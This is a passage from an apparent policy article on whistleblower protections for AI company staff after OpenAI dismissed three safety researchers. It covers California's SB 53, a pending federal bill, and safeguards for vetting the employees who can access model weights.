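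Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they set a deadline of 13 November. They also cited two employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

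The evidence of a chilling effect comes mainly from the researchers. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented, which could reflect fear or ordinary legal advice. It is still reasonable to expect some chilling effect, because a safety researcher who disagrees with management, talks to outside auditors and uses encrypted chat shows several of the signs that an insider threat team looks for. Staff who know this may stop criticizing management as well as give up the habits that look suspicious.

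### Which disclosures the law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him withholding judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

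A whistleblower law that protects only reports of illegal conduct misses many of the dangers AI staff worry about. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the risks he and others feared weren't yet illegal. His case also shows that shares can deter staff from criticising their employer as well as from stealing.

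California's *SB 53* partly closes this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. It covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a kind listed in the law.

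Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

This could matter for Korbak and Balesni, who raised concerns inside the company and also talked to outsiders. If either man brought a claim, it would probably depend on whether his internal warnings concerned a catastrophic risk as the law defines it and contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to produce strong evidence of the breach, which it has not described.

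LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports to the authorities that a large developer is not following its published safety framework. If a company promised in its framework to recheck the people who can copy its weights and then stopped, a security officer could report this to the Attorney General and be protected. The law would not protect a contractor doing the same work, because it covers only employees. LawAI also points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while a large developer has revenue of more than $500 million a year. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more than the fine.

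Contractors would gain protection under the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover reports of security lapses that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology, and poorly guarded weights fit that description. The bill was still pending in November 2026. The federal AI package that would leave ICRAA in place would replace state laws on frontier AI safety, including California's, with federal ones, according to the office of a lawmaker who helped write it. Congress could therefore weaken protection for critics unless it includes SB 53's whistleblower rules in the package.

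### Safeguards for staff

Limiting the checks to people who can copy or change the weights keeps the company out of most employees' private lives. It also reduces the number of people who might avoid seeing a doctor for fear of the checks. A company that rechecks everybody to look fair extends these harms to staff whose removal would not protect the weights.

Written criteria would help staff who don't know what is allowed. The criteria should cover contact with auditors as explicitly as contact with foreign officials, stating which organisations staff may talk to, about what, on which apps, and who can approve an exception. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind, and thezvi called such rules an early test of the company's good faith. Clear rules also protect the company, because an employee who breaks one cannot easily say that everybody did the same.

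Managers need to be able to report worrying changes in an employee, but a manager could use a security concern to get rid of a critic or a poor performer without going through the usual procedure. Managers should therefore pass concerns to a reviewer outside their department, who would tell them only whether the person's access had changed. Nobody whose decisions the employee has criticised should judge the case. Information about an employee's debts, family troubles or foreign ties should never reach a pay or promotion committee.

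An appeal is the main protection against mistaken identity, outdated records and false accusations. The employee needs written reasons specific enough to answer, and an appeal decided by someone who took no part in the original decision. If the company has to keep a source confidential, it can still give the substance of the allegation. It should continue the person's pay until the appeal ends, since an employee without income may have to drop the appeal and find another job.

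Vetting files can themselves become a danger if they are stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background investigation records of about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. With a company's vetting files, a blackmailer would know who is in debt, who has a sick parent abroad and who can reach the weights. The company should delete reports once it has used them, delete false alerts soon after identifying them, and keep a short record of each decision. It shouldn't delete everything at once, though, because someone who believes the company punished them for speaking out may need the file as evidence. Grassley's bill would give people six years to bring a claim, so someone outside the security team should keep the remaining records until that time limit has passed.
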